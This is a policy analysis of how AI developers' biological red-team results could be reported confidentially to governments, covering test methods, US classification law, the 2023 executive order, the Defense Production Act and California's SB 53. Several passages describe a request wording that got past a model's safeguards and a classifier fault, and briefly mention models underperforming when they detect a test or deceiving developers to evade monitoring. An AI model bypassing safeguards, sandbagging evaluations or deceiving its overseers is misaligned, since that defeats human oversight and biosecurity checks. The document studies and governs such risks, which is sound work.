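# Confidential Reporting of AI Biological Red-Team Results to Governments as an Alternative to Classification

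## What do biological red-team results contain, and what can be done with them besides publishing?

Before releasing a new model, frontier developers (the legal term for companies that train the most capable general AI systems) test whether it could help someone make or use a biological weapon. What they or their outside testers find is called a biological red-team result. Parts of such a result would be dangerous in the wrong hands. One way to handle this is confidential reporting, in which the developer gives the result to a public authority that must protect it but does not classify it. The United States imposed a federal reporting duty on developers in 2023, and California and the European Union have since passed their own laws.

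Biological results are hard to handle because the same knowledge often serves both medicine and weapons. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Irish Times article republished from the Financial Times, that the information behind a bioweapon also goes into an antidote or a vaccine. Risks that arise from the spread of true information are called information hazards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, counts them among the reasons why the size of AI's contribution to biological risk remains so uncertain. When researchers withhold results because they fear the consequences of publishing, others have less evidence to work with.

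### How developers test for biological risk

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) names three main methods: automated tests, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

The automated tests include question sets much like exams. The Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, consists of hard questions about research and laboratory work with viruses, and testers compare a model's score with those of PhD-level experts. SecureBio, which tests models for AI companies, ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. An early version of the model scored about 61%, against 21.6% for the experts (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

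Such a score depends on how the tester counts refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out. On one of its own tests, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training may hide a capability the model still has. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the results for GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI offers only to organisations it approves. The model answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, and its adjusted score was 85.0%. OpenAI's indicative threshold for its "High" level of biological capability is 80%, so the model exceeded it on this test only when refusals counted as correct.

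Question sets measure what a model can answer, not what a person could do with the answers. Expert red-teaming gets a little closer to the second. Specialists pose as adversaries, ask dangerous questions and judge whether the replies would be useful. In a variant that Anthropic ran on Claude Mythos 5.2, teams worked with the model on set scenarios, one of them about viruses that infect bacteria, and graders marked their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages from Anthropic's account that thezvi quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-teaming exercises because they tend to stop as soon as harmful text appears and rarely establish what the same people could have done with a search engine.

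Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources, such as the internet. One group gets the model, another gets only the internet, and both attempt the same tasks. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse hazardous biology questions, treats these studies as the direct test of the threat, but describes them as expensive, slow and ethically constrained.

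Red teams also cannot use real weapons tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that running or publishing a study of AI help with biological weapons work might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Researchers therefore substitute harmless procedures, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, told the Financial Times that nobody can test biology end to end, because nobody can test a person building a bioweapon. Some testing has moved into simulation. In one case described by OpenAI, an outside firm had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

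Biological red-team results have no common form. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs uplift trials with experts, that the trials follow no shared standard, and that outsiders cannot replicate them. It also reports that a model may do worse when the situation looks like a test, so a low score can mean either that the model is weak or that the test failed to draw out what it can do.

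Testers also want to know what a model can do without its safeguards. A commercial model usually has two kinds of protection. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate software, called classifiers, blocks suspicious exchanges. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave SecureBio versions with all the public safeguards, versions with the biological classifiers off, and a "railfree" version with neither kind of protection. Testing the versions with reduced safeguards gives an idea of what a user could obtain by getting round the safeguards, or what a user with special access can already obtain.

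SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on October 26, 2026 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. An early version with the classifiers off had refused only 2.1% of the requests on a benchmark of hazardous tasks, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them in the same condition. The versions with full safeguards had blocked the requests. OpenAI, the only party that could fix the fault, then supplied a changed version that refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. SecureBio made the finding public in a summary on December 2, after the fault had been fixed.

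### The conclusion, the method and the hazardous content

A red-team result has three layers, which differ greatly in how much harm they could do. The conclusion is a judgement of whether the model has reached a risk threshold. The method covers the tasks, the scoring and the human baseline scores. The hazardous content consists of transcripts of the model's answers and records of how safeguards failed.

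Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reaches a typical conclusion. The model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon (a level Anthropic calls CB-1). It could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon (CB-2). Anthropic held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

Conclusions like this leave out much of the evidence behind them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for an earlier product, reports that the company applied its High level as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. GPT-Rosalind-6 got the same label after its adjusted scores passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests. Someone who sees only "High" cannot tell the two situations apart. thezvi similarly complains that as Anthropic's numbers go up, the company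 finds that the model has not reached the next threshold, but readers never learn which number would have reached it.

The conclusion is the safest part of a red-team result to share, though it can still do some harm by pointing people to a dangerous model. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends that reports of biological tests name the models so that others can interpret and repeat the work. But it advises against drawing attention to a model that is both unusually good at producing harmful information and poorly protected.

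The method lets an outsider check the conclusion, and small details in it matter. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered a SecureBio score in the card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports, because the tester had run that model with web search on and the comparison models with it off. But parts of the method are hazardous. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on tests of this kind, warns that techniques for drawing dangerous capabilities out of one model could help a bad actor do the same with similar models. Publication can also spoil a test, because if developers train a model to pass it, a pass no longer indicates anything about risk. One of OpenAI's newer tests, which Turner describes, has the model predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet made public, and the test would be much less useful once they did.

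Developers have mostly settled this tension by giving little detail about their methods. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* describes red-team campaigns that are run in private and summarized briefly, with too little methodological detail for outsiders to reproduce them.

The case against publishing is far stronger when results contain hazardous content. A transcript in which a model gives real help with a weapon would give readers the same help, and a description of how a safeguard failed may help them bypass the next model's safeguards.

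An invented case, the example finding, helps keep the layers apart. A frontier developer is a few weeks from releasing a model. Its own biologists and an outside testing firm examine two versions, one with all the safeguards and one with none. Trained biologists do much better at one stage of work on a known dangerous pathogen with the unprotected version than with the internet alone. The testers also find a way of wording requests that gets some of the same help from the safeguarded version, which the developer plans to release. The developer concludes that the model has reached its threshold for biological risk and strengthens the safeguards, after which the wording stops working. Nobody can be sure that a variation on the wording would also fail, or that the original would fail against a rival company's model.

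| Layer | In the example finding | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model reached the developer's biological threshold; the safeguards had a gap, which the developer has closed | Learn that the model is worth attacking |
| Method | The tasks, the marking scheme, the biologists' scores with and without the model, the versions under test | Check the conclusion, or copy the techniques that drew out the dangerous answers |
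| Hazardous content | Transcripts of the useful answers; the wording that got past the safeguards | Use the answers, or try the wording on other models |

### Publishing, classifying and reporting in confidence

A developer can publish its red-team results. Developers already publish conclusions and some of their methods in system cards, the public documents that accompany a new model. A developer can also publish with redactions; Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the scope of its redactions. Publication informs everyone at once, including rival developers and independent scientists, but it cannot be undone.

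A government can classify the finding if the law allows it. Classifying it means formally marking it as secret and limiting it to cleared people with a need to know, with criminal penalties for violations.

A developer can also report its results to governments in confidence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), an early blueprint, proposes that developers regularly give governments information about their most capable models. For biology, it lists "government actors only" as the recipients, and they would receive much more than the conclusion. Developers would describe their test methods, the size and skills of the red team, and the techniques they used to bring out a model's full ability. They would also report what the model could do in each of several kinds of dangerous work, how much it added to what people can do without AI, and how they limited information hazards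 while testing.

Confidential reporting produces unclassified material that is protected by something other than classification, such as a statute, a contract or an official's duty of secrecy. In US law, "Confidential" with a capital C has a different meaning. It is the lowest of the three levels of classified information.

### What the US government can classify

The general rules for US secrets are in Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed on December 29, 2009. The National Archives office that oversees the system reproduces the text as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An official may classify information only when all four of these conditions hold:

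1. The official has original classification authority, the power to classify something for the first time. The President, the Vice President and agency heads and officials whom the President designates hold it, as do officials to whom they delegate it in writing.
2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one or more of eight categories.
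4. The official determines that an unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

The classification level depends on the expected harm, which is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify, the official must not classify. Classification lasts ten years by default and may last up to 25, although the order exempts key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction from the usual time limit.

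The subject of the example finding would not prevent its classification. One of the eight categories is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Another covers vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security, which might include the failed safeguard. The order forbids classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. That could protect some ordinary laboratory know-how in the question sets, but it would hardly protect a transcript of a model helping with a weapon. An official could probably also describe the damage that disclosure would cause.

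The second condition is the obstacle. The developer is a private company whose employees, along with a firm it hired, ran the tests for the company's own purposes, and the records are on the company's computers. No agency owns, commissioned or controls the finding. The order defines "information" as only knowledge that the government owns, produced, had produced or controls, so the example finding does not count as "information", however dangerous it may be.

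The order requires an agency's employees, contractors, licensees and grantees to protect any information they produce that they believe needs classification, and to send it promptly to the agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. A federal contract might bring a developer under this rule, but its findings would still have to meet all four conditions for classification. A safety test that a company ran for its own product does not obviously become government information because the company also sells to an agency.

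The government's power to classify red-team results is clearer when its own staff produce them, as they do at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models by agreement with developers. If CAISI's testers had discovered the gap in the safeguards, an official could have classified their account of it. That order would not have covered the same account if the company's red team had written it a week earlier.

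The developer might also give an agency a copy. Whether that puts the contents "under the control" of the government is debatable, since the order does not define control. An official who thinks it does could classify the agency's copy, and the order permits this even after someone has requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act, provided that a senior official takes part and reviews the document individually. Classification may have little effect on the company's originals, because the order's own sanctions apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, and a developer that is none of these faces little risk from them. If the agency did classify the finding, the engineers who have to repair the safeguard might need security clearances to read the government's version.

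### The nuclear exception

US law on nuclear secrets has no ownership condition. Executive Order 13526 leaves these secrets to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which has its own category, Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines this as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the fissile material for weapons and reactors), or its use in producing energy. Data stay in the category until officials remove them. Under the section of the act reprinted in Counsel Stack's *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, the responsible commission determines from time to time which data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security", and declassifies them.

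The definition uses the words "all data" and does not mention who made them. The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* reports the interpretation that nuclear information in the United States is therefore "born classified", even if no government agency created it. Nuclear weapons data are secret until an official makes them public, whereas under the executive order information is open until an official classifies it, and doubt counts in favour of openness.

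If the developer in the example had also tested its model on nuclear weapons and obtained a working design detail, that transcript would have been Restricted Data from the moment it existed, under the "born classified" reading of the Atomic Energy Act. This would have been so even though the transcript was on a private company's server and no official knew about it. The biological transcript has no such status, because the act is specific to atomic weapons and nuclear material. Its secrecy depends at first on the company's discretion and, once the company reports it, also on whatever duty of confidence binds the officials who receive it.

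## What did the 2023 federal order make AI developers report, and what replaced it?

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required some companies to give the federal government the results of their biological red-teaming. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Federal officials now rely on what developers share voluntarily, and Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models focuses on cyberattacks.

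### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intention to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models." The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and is useful in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

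A model that could give dangerous help without safeguards still met the order's definition if the developer released it with safeguards in place. The developer in the example finding therefore could not have avoided the reporting duty by arguing that only the version without safeguards gave trained biologists much help.

The definition depends on what a model can do, which a company may not know until it has trained and tested the model. The order therefore set thresholds based on computing power, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

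- more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train any model;
- more than 10^23 operations to train a model that learns mainly from biological sequence data, such as the sequences of DNA or proteins.

Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if the clusters had fast connections between machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, which no real training run sustains, a cluster would reach the general threshold for models in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in about 17 minutes.

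As worded, the clause that set the thresholds probably included specialised biological models, because it applied to "any model" above them. But the lower threshold is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a model trained only on protein sequences is not "trained on broad data" and may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

Companies had to report how they trained their models, how they protected the training from sophisticated threats, and how the models performed in red-team tests. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run) and how they protected them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's technical standards agency, had 270 days to produce guidance on red-teaming, and companies would then report the results of tests based on it.

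Until the guidance existed, companies had to report "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects. One was whether a model made it easier for non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop, acquire and use biological weapons. The others were a model's ability to discover and exploit software vulnerabilities, to use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and to copy or spread itself. Companies also had to describe the measures they had taken to meet safety objectives.

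This requirement would have covered much of the example finding, but not clearly all of it. The scores of the developer's own biologists were results of the company's testing, but whether an outside firm's results counted was more debatable. The order did not specify whether "results" meant the conclusion, the method or the transcripts. In describing its safety measures, the developer could have reported that it had strengthened its safeguards without giving the wording that had once got past them. Section 4.2 also did not require anyone to run a biological test, so a company that had never run one had no results to send.

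The law firm Covington & Burling advised in *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) that the reporting requirements might not affect most AI systems, because they applied only to models that both posed a "serious risk" and met the technical conditions.

*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that other parts of the order also dealt with biological weapons. The Secretary of Energy had to develop tools to test whether models could produce outputs that posed biological and other threats. The Secretary of Homeland Security had to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make biological weapons, consult AI companies and outside evaluators, and recommend rules to the President. The Commerce Department collected the red-team results, but section 4.2 did not instruct it to pass them to the other two departments.

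### The Defense Production Act and its confidentiality rule

A president needs a statute to impose a duty like this on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President demand information, reports and records from any person, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as far as is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Officials must first define an inquiry's scope and purpose and check that no federal agency already has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.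 The fine would be trivial for a frontier developer, but a court can also order a company to answer and punish it for contempt if it does not.

Section 705(d) protects information the government obtains in this way if the President deems it confidential or the person supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Nobody may then publish or disclose it unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. A wilful breach carries the same maximum penalty as a refusal to answer.

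The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs industry surveys under this power, and its regulations go further. They treat every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks, and an under secretary decides whether to disclose one. Private non-disclosure agreements do not excuse anyone from answering, so a contract with a developer would not alone have let an outside testing firm refuse a survey. An answer that gives only aggregate information where the survey asks for specifics counts as non-compliant, so a developer asked for the scores behind a judgement would have failed to comply if it sent only the word "High".

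For the example finding, this rule has some advantages over classification. Officials would not need to show that the government owned or controlled the finding, or that disclosing it would damage national security. Because the rule applies to information the government has obtained, the developer's engineers could keep working from their own records without security clearances. The under secretary could also authorise disclosure for national defence, for instance to warn a rival developer whose model might be vulnerable to the same wording.

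This protection is weaker than classification, however, because section 705(d) forbids disclosure but does not require clearances, secure storage or a need to know. From 1953 to 1992 the section also generally barred disclosing a price-control agency's records "to another Federal agency". Congress removed that paragraph, and the present text neither forbids nor expressly permits sharing between agencies. Homeland Security's experts on biological weapons might therefore have needed legal advice before reading a developer's answers.

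### Was the Act stretched?

Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a law made to mobilise industry for war has become a general tool of presidential economic intervention, under an ever-expanding definition of national defence. His main complaint is that administrations of both parties have used it to subsidise favoured industries. Asking companies for information costs far less than a subsidy and distorts markets less. But the worry about definitions also applies to AI reporting, because biological red-team results have little obvious connection to industrial capacity.

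The Commerce Department answered this concern in the Federal Register (2024). It argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government needed to know whether American models would be available, reliable and secure enough for the defence industry. It justified collecting biological results by arguing that the government also had to prepare the defence industry for the possibility that foreign adversaries or non-state actors would use the models to develop weapons. The results would help officials decide whether to invest in industry, counteract dangerous capabilities, or ensure adequate safeguards against theft and misuse.

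The Act's definition of "national defense" includes homeland security, which gives some support to using the Act to collect biological results. Section 705 also expressly allows the President to require reports "by regulation". But the link between biological results and industry is weak. The Bureau's surveys mostly ask about employment, supply chains, finances and research, although some include a few non-standard questions. Biological results would be most useful to officials who guard against attacks, even if no defence contractor ever used the model. A one-off survey that included some biological questions would be easier to defend as an industry study than a permanent duty to report on weapons risks.

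### The proposed rule of September 2024

On September 11, 2024, the Bureau proposed creating a permanent reporting duty by adding section 702.7 to its survey regulations. The section would have applied to anyone in the United States, and any American company, that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a large enough computing cluster, or planned to do so within six months.

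| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The company emails the Bureau a notice of its current and planned activities | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| The Bureau sends the company detailed questions | None stated |
| The company answers | 30 days after receiving the questions |
| The company corrects an incomplete answer | 14 days after the Bureau points it out |
| The company answers follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
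| A company with no further activities confirms this | Each quarter, for seven quarters |

The Bureau's questions had to cover training and its security, the ownership and protection of model weights, and red-team results along with the company's safety measures. They also had to cover "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models and any risks to national security. The Bureau said that Executive Order 14110 mandated this last topic, but section 4.2 of the order does not include it. The addition would have let officials ask about nearly any danger, including biological dangers that a company had noticed outside a formal red-team exercise.

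The proposed section dropped the lower threshold for biological models. The Bureau explained that "a separate survey" would address models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Frontier developers would still have had to report biological results on general models that passed the 10^26 threshold, but the section left out specialised tools, some of which may be more directly useful than a chatbot for designing proteins or genomes.

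The proposed section also dropped the interim duty's list of biological and other dangers, referring only to "relevant AI red-team testing". The Bureau repeated the list in its explanation as something the government required, so it evidently meant to ask about biological weapons. But if a later official had chosen not to ask, the proposed section would not have obliged a company to send its biological results.

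Quarterly reporting would have been slow relative to model releases. In 2026, SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra for testing eleven days after what would have been a notification date, and OpenAI released the model 22 days after that. If the Bureau had sent its questions on the day SecureBio got access, OpenAI's answers would have been due eight days after the release. The proposal also gave officials no power to delay a release while they read the answers. The government would have had a record of what models could do, but it could not have reliably received a warning in time to act.

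The Bureau described the information it would collect as "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store that information, more than seven months after sending out its first survey.

### What companies reported before the revocation

The Bureau sent that mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, to companies that the government had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. In its September 2024 notice, the Bureau reported that it had collected information responsive to section 4.2(a) and referred to companies that had completed the survey.

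It is much less clear what the companies reported. The Bureau did not name them or describe their answers, which its regulations prohibited it from disclosing. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time, and noted that the general threshold was higher than the computing power used to train "all or virtually all models in use". The survey also asked about plans, so a company could have had something to report before it had trained a model that large. But there may have been few or no finished models above the threshold to red-team, and the public cannot tell whether the Bureau received any biological results.

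Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI, and to give all available exemptions in the meantime.

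The proposed rule never took effect. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a tracker of AI laws and policies, listed it as not finalised in November 2024. The rule would have added section 702.7 to the survey rules, but on July 25, 2026, those rules still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

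Executive Order 14179 gives no specific instruction about the survey answers the government already holds. Their protection comes from section 705(d), part of a statute that a president cannot repeal by executive order, so it does not depend on the revoked order.

### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

Since the order was revoked, the main federal channel for biological results has been voluntary testing by CAISI.

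The change from mandatory reporting to voluntary agreements also affected confidentiality. Section 705(d) covers information "obtained under this section", which does not include results that a company volunteers to CAISI unless officials also invoke section 705. The criminal penalty for leaking a survey answer would therefore probably not apply to volunteered results. The company would have to rely on the terms of its agreement, exemptions from public-records law, and other rules that bind federal employees.

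On June 2, 2026, Trump partly reversed course by signing Executive Order 14409, under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days. CIO Dive, a technology news site, calls the order a "striking about-face" and attributes it to the debut of Anthropic's Mythos, which made the White House reconsider the government's role in evaluating new models. An earlier draft called for a review of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought was too long.

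Executive Order 14409's scheme applies to "covered frontier models". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes its purpose as expanding voluntary oversight for national security without requiring a licence or clearance before release. The report also notes that some of its tasks resemble those in Biden's Executive Order 14110. However, companies can refuse access under the new order, whereas a company that ignored the survey under Biden's order risked prosecution.

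The government assesses cyber capability with classified benchmarks. It owns these tests, so they meet the ownership condition that keeps officials from classifying a company's findings. Secrecy keeps the tests useful, but a developer may learn that its model is dangerous without learning which tasks showed it. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, noted that assessments would go to AI developers and researchers only "as appropriate". They thought public confidence in the scheme would depend on how it balanced national security against transparency and congressional oversight.

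Biology has no comparable place in the order. Brianna Rosen, who directs research on frontier security at the institute, accepted the focus on cyber capability but argued that officials should also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when they decide which models to cover. Otherwise, she warned, the government might miss other dangers. If the model in the example finding had unremarkable cyber skills, its biological results would not clearly bring it under the scheme, and the developer could release it without telling any federal official what its biologists had found.

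The administration finalised the framework for voluntary access in August 2026 but had not published it by September, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected. Under the Biden-era survey, the Commerce Department kept companies' answers secret, but anyone could read the rules on what it might ask, who might see the answers and the penalties for officials who leaked them. Because the new framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions biological findings or judge how well it protects them.

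### Could the duty return?

Congress could write a reporting duty into law, possibly through the annual defence bill, which it has passed for 65 years running. According to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, the House passed its version in July 2026, while the Senate's had stalled before reaching the floor. As of October 29, 2026, AI was still among the subjects negotiators were likely to contest.

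A future administration might not need a new law, or a final rule like the one proposed in 2024, to ask every frontier developer for its biological red-team results. Trump's revocation removed Biden's instruction to use section 705 but did not change the section itself. The Bureau's existing regulations already allow it to send a compulsory survey and require it to keep the answers confidential.

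This depends on the Defense Production Act remaining in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A bill to extend them by five years passed a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April, but it had no counterpart in the Senate in mid-August. The bill would also put more emphasis on public health events in the definition of national defence, which could strengthen the legal basis for a survey about biological risk. At least part of the Act was still in use in late October, when the administration planned to use the Act's funding to increase refining output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

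The expiry date also matters for the confidentiality of the answers companies gave in 2024. Under section 705, the President's power to demand information lasts for two years after the Act ceases to be in effect, but a note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry clause for the end of the section as a whole. If the whole section lapsed, the government could still prosecute an official for an earlier leak, because the Act preserves prosecutions for offences committed before its powers end. The Act has no such provision for later leaks.

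## Which biological findings must be reported to California, and which does the law miss?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers must send confidential reports to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) when they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, and when a "critical safety incident" occurs. Most biological red-team results fall into neither category. If the developer plans to release the model, it summarises the result in a public report instead, and a dangerous test result that has hurt nobody is not an incident.

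### Which companies and models the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same general threshold as in Biden's order. The total includes operations used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning or other material changes. When a developer adapts one of its general models for biologists, as OpenAI did with GPT-Rosalind-6, the operations used to train the general model count too.

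The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. That definition excludes tools trained only on DNA or protein sequences, which Biden's order had tried to cover with a lower computing threshold. The maker of such a tool would not have to report on it to California, however much computing power the tool used.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), gives the bill's earlier threshold as $100 million. Only large developers have to share summaries of their risk assessments. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had revenue below the current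 threshold would have to report critical safety incidents, but not its biological test results.

### When a biological danger is a "catastrophic risk"

The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

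The law does not define "expert-level assistance". In the example finding, the unprotected model greatly improved the work of trained biologists, which could fairly be called expert-level assistance. But it did so at only one stage, and a developer could argue that this does not amount to assistance in creating a weapon.

The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. In an uplift study, biologists who had only the internet did much worse than those who also had a model, so the model apparently provided something that the internet did not. But it might only have gathered and explained published facts. According to the committee's analysis, this is a new danger because a search engine might point someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can synthesise the information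 and guide the user. The exclusion refers only to "information", so it is unclear whether it covers skilled guidance through published material.

Safeguards matter more under California's law than they did under Biden's order, which covered a model even if its safeguards blocked the dangerous answers. California's definition depends on whether there is a material risk of disaster, so the developer in the example could argue that its strengthened safeguards had made the risk immaterial. The law would still require it to summarise its assessment, whatever the assessment concluded.

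### Summaries of risk from internal use

Every three months, a large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk "resulting from internal use" of its frontier models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing.

A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It may redact these summaries to protect public safety. They cover only released models, but the most serious risks may emerge well before release, according to the committee's analysis. The analysis quoted a group of experts, convened by Newsom, who were concerned that capable systems might learn to deceive people and evade oversight.

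An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments as well. Legislators replaced this requirement with confidential summaries, one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. The confidential channel was therefore a compromise over how much companies had to publish about unreleased models, and it was not designed for hazardous biology.

The example finding probably falls outside it. The developer tested the model to decide whether to release it, and the danger was that a customer would get help with a weapon. In ordinary language, that risk results from deployment. The statute supports this reading because its definition of catastrophic risk lists "use" and "deployment" separately, and because it defines deployment as making a model available to a third party.

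The biologists' scores could arguably still fall under the reporting rule, because the law does not define "internal use" and an employee could misuse the version without safeguards that exists inside the company. If the developer assessed that danger and relied on the scores, it would have to send Cal OES a summary. But the law does not require a biological test for internal use. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages internal risks, and according to the committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for its contents.

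The much stronger reading is that the summaries cover only assessments of models used for internal purposes. The statute's wording is narrow, and that analysis also describes the summaries this way. One sentence elsewhere in the analysis refers to assessments of developers' "frontier models" without mentioning internal use, and read alone, it would include the example finding.

Cal OES would therefore learn about the example finding from the public report, at the same time as everyone else. The report would probably disclose that the model had reached the developer's biological threshold. It would not have to include the biologists' individual scores or the wording that got past the safeguards, and the law does not require the developer to send Cal OES the passages it redacts. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed the state's Attorney General to request unredacted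 copies of developers' safety records.

The law may miss more when the finding is worse. If the biologists' scores alarmed the developer enough that it cancelled the release, it would not have to write a public report. A thief could still steal the model's weights, but the developer would not have to tell any California official that the model existed unless its staff kept using it and the developer assessed the risk of that use.

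### Critical safety incidents

The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out does not count.

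Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must cover the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it was associated with internal use.

In the example finding, nobody stole the weights or came to harm, and the model did not deceive anyone, so the developer has no incident to report. The same would be true if the testers had found the gap a week after release, when thousands of people were already using the model, as long as nobody had been harmed through it.

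The omission looks deliberate. According to the committee's analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed some incident categories to events that result in harm. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a commentator's summary, notes that the amendments added death or bodily injury to the definitions of incidents involving model weights and loss of control. Legislators thus considered which events to cover even when no harm results, and kept only deception.

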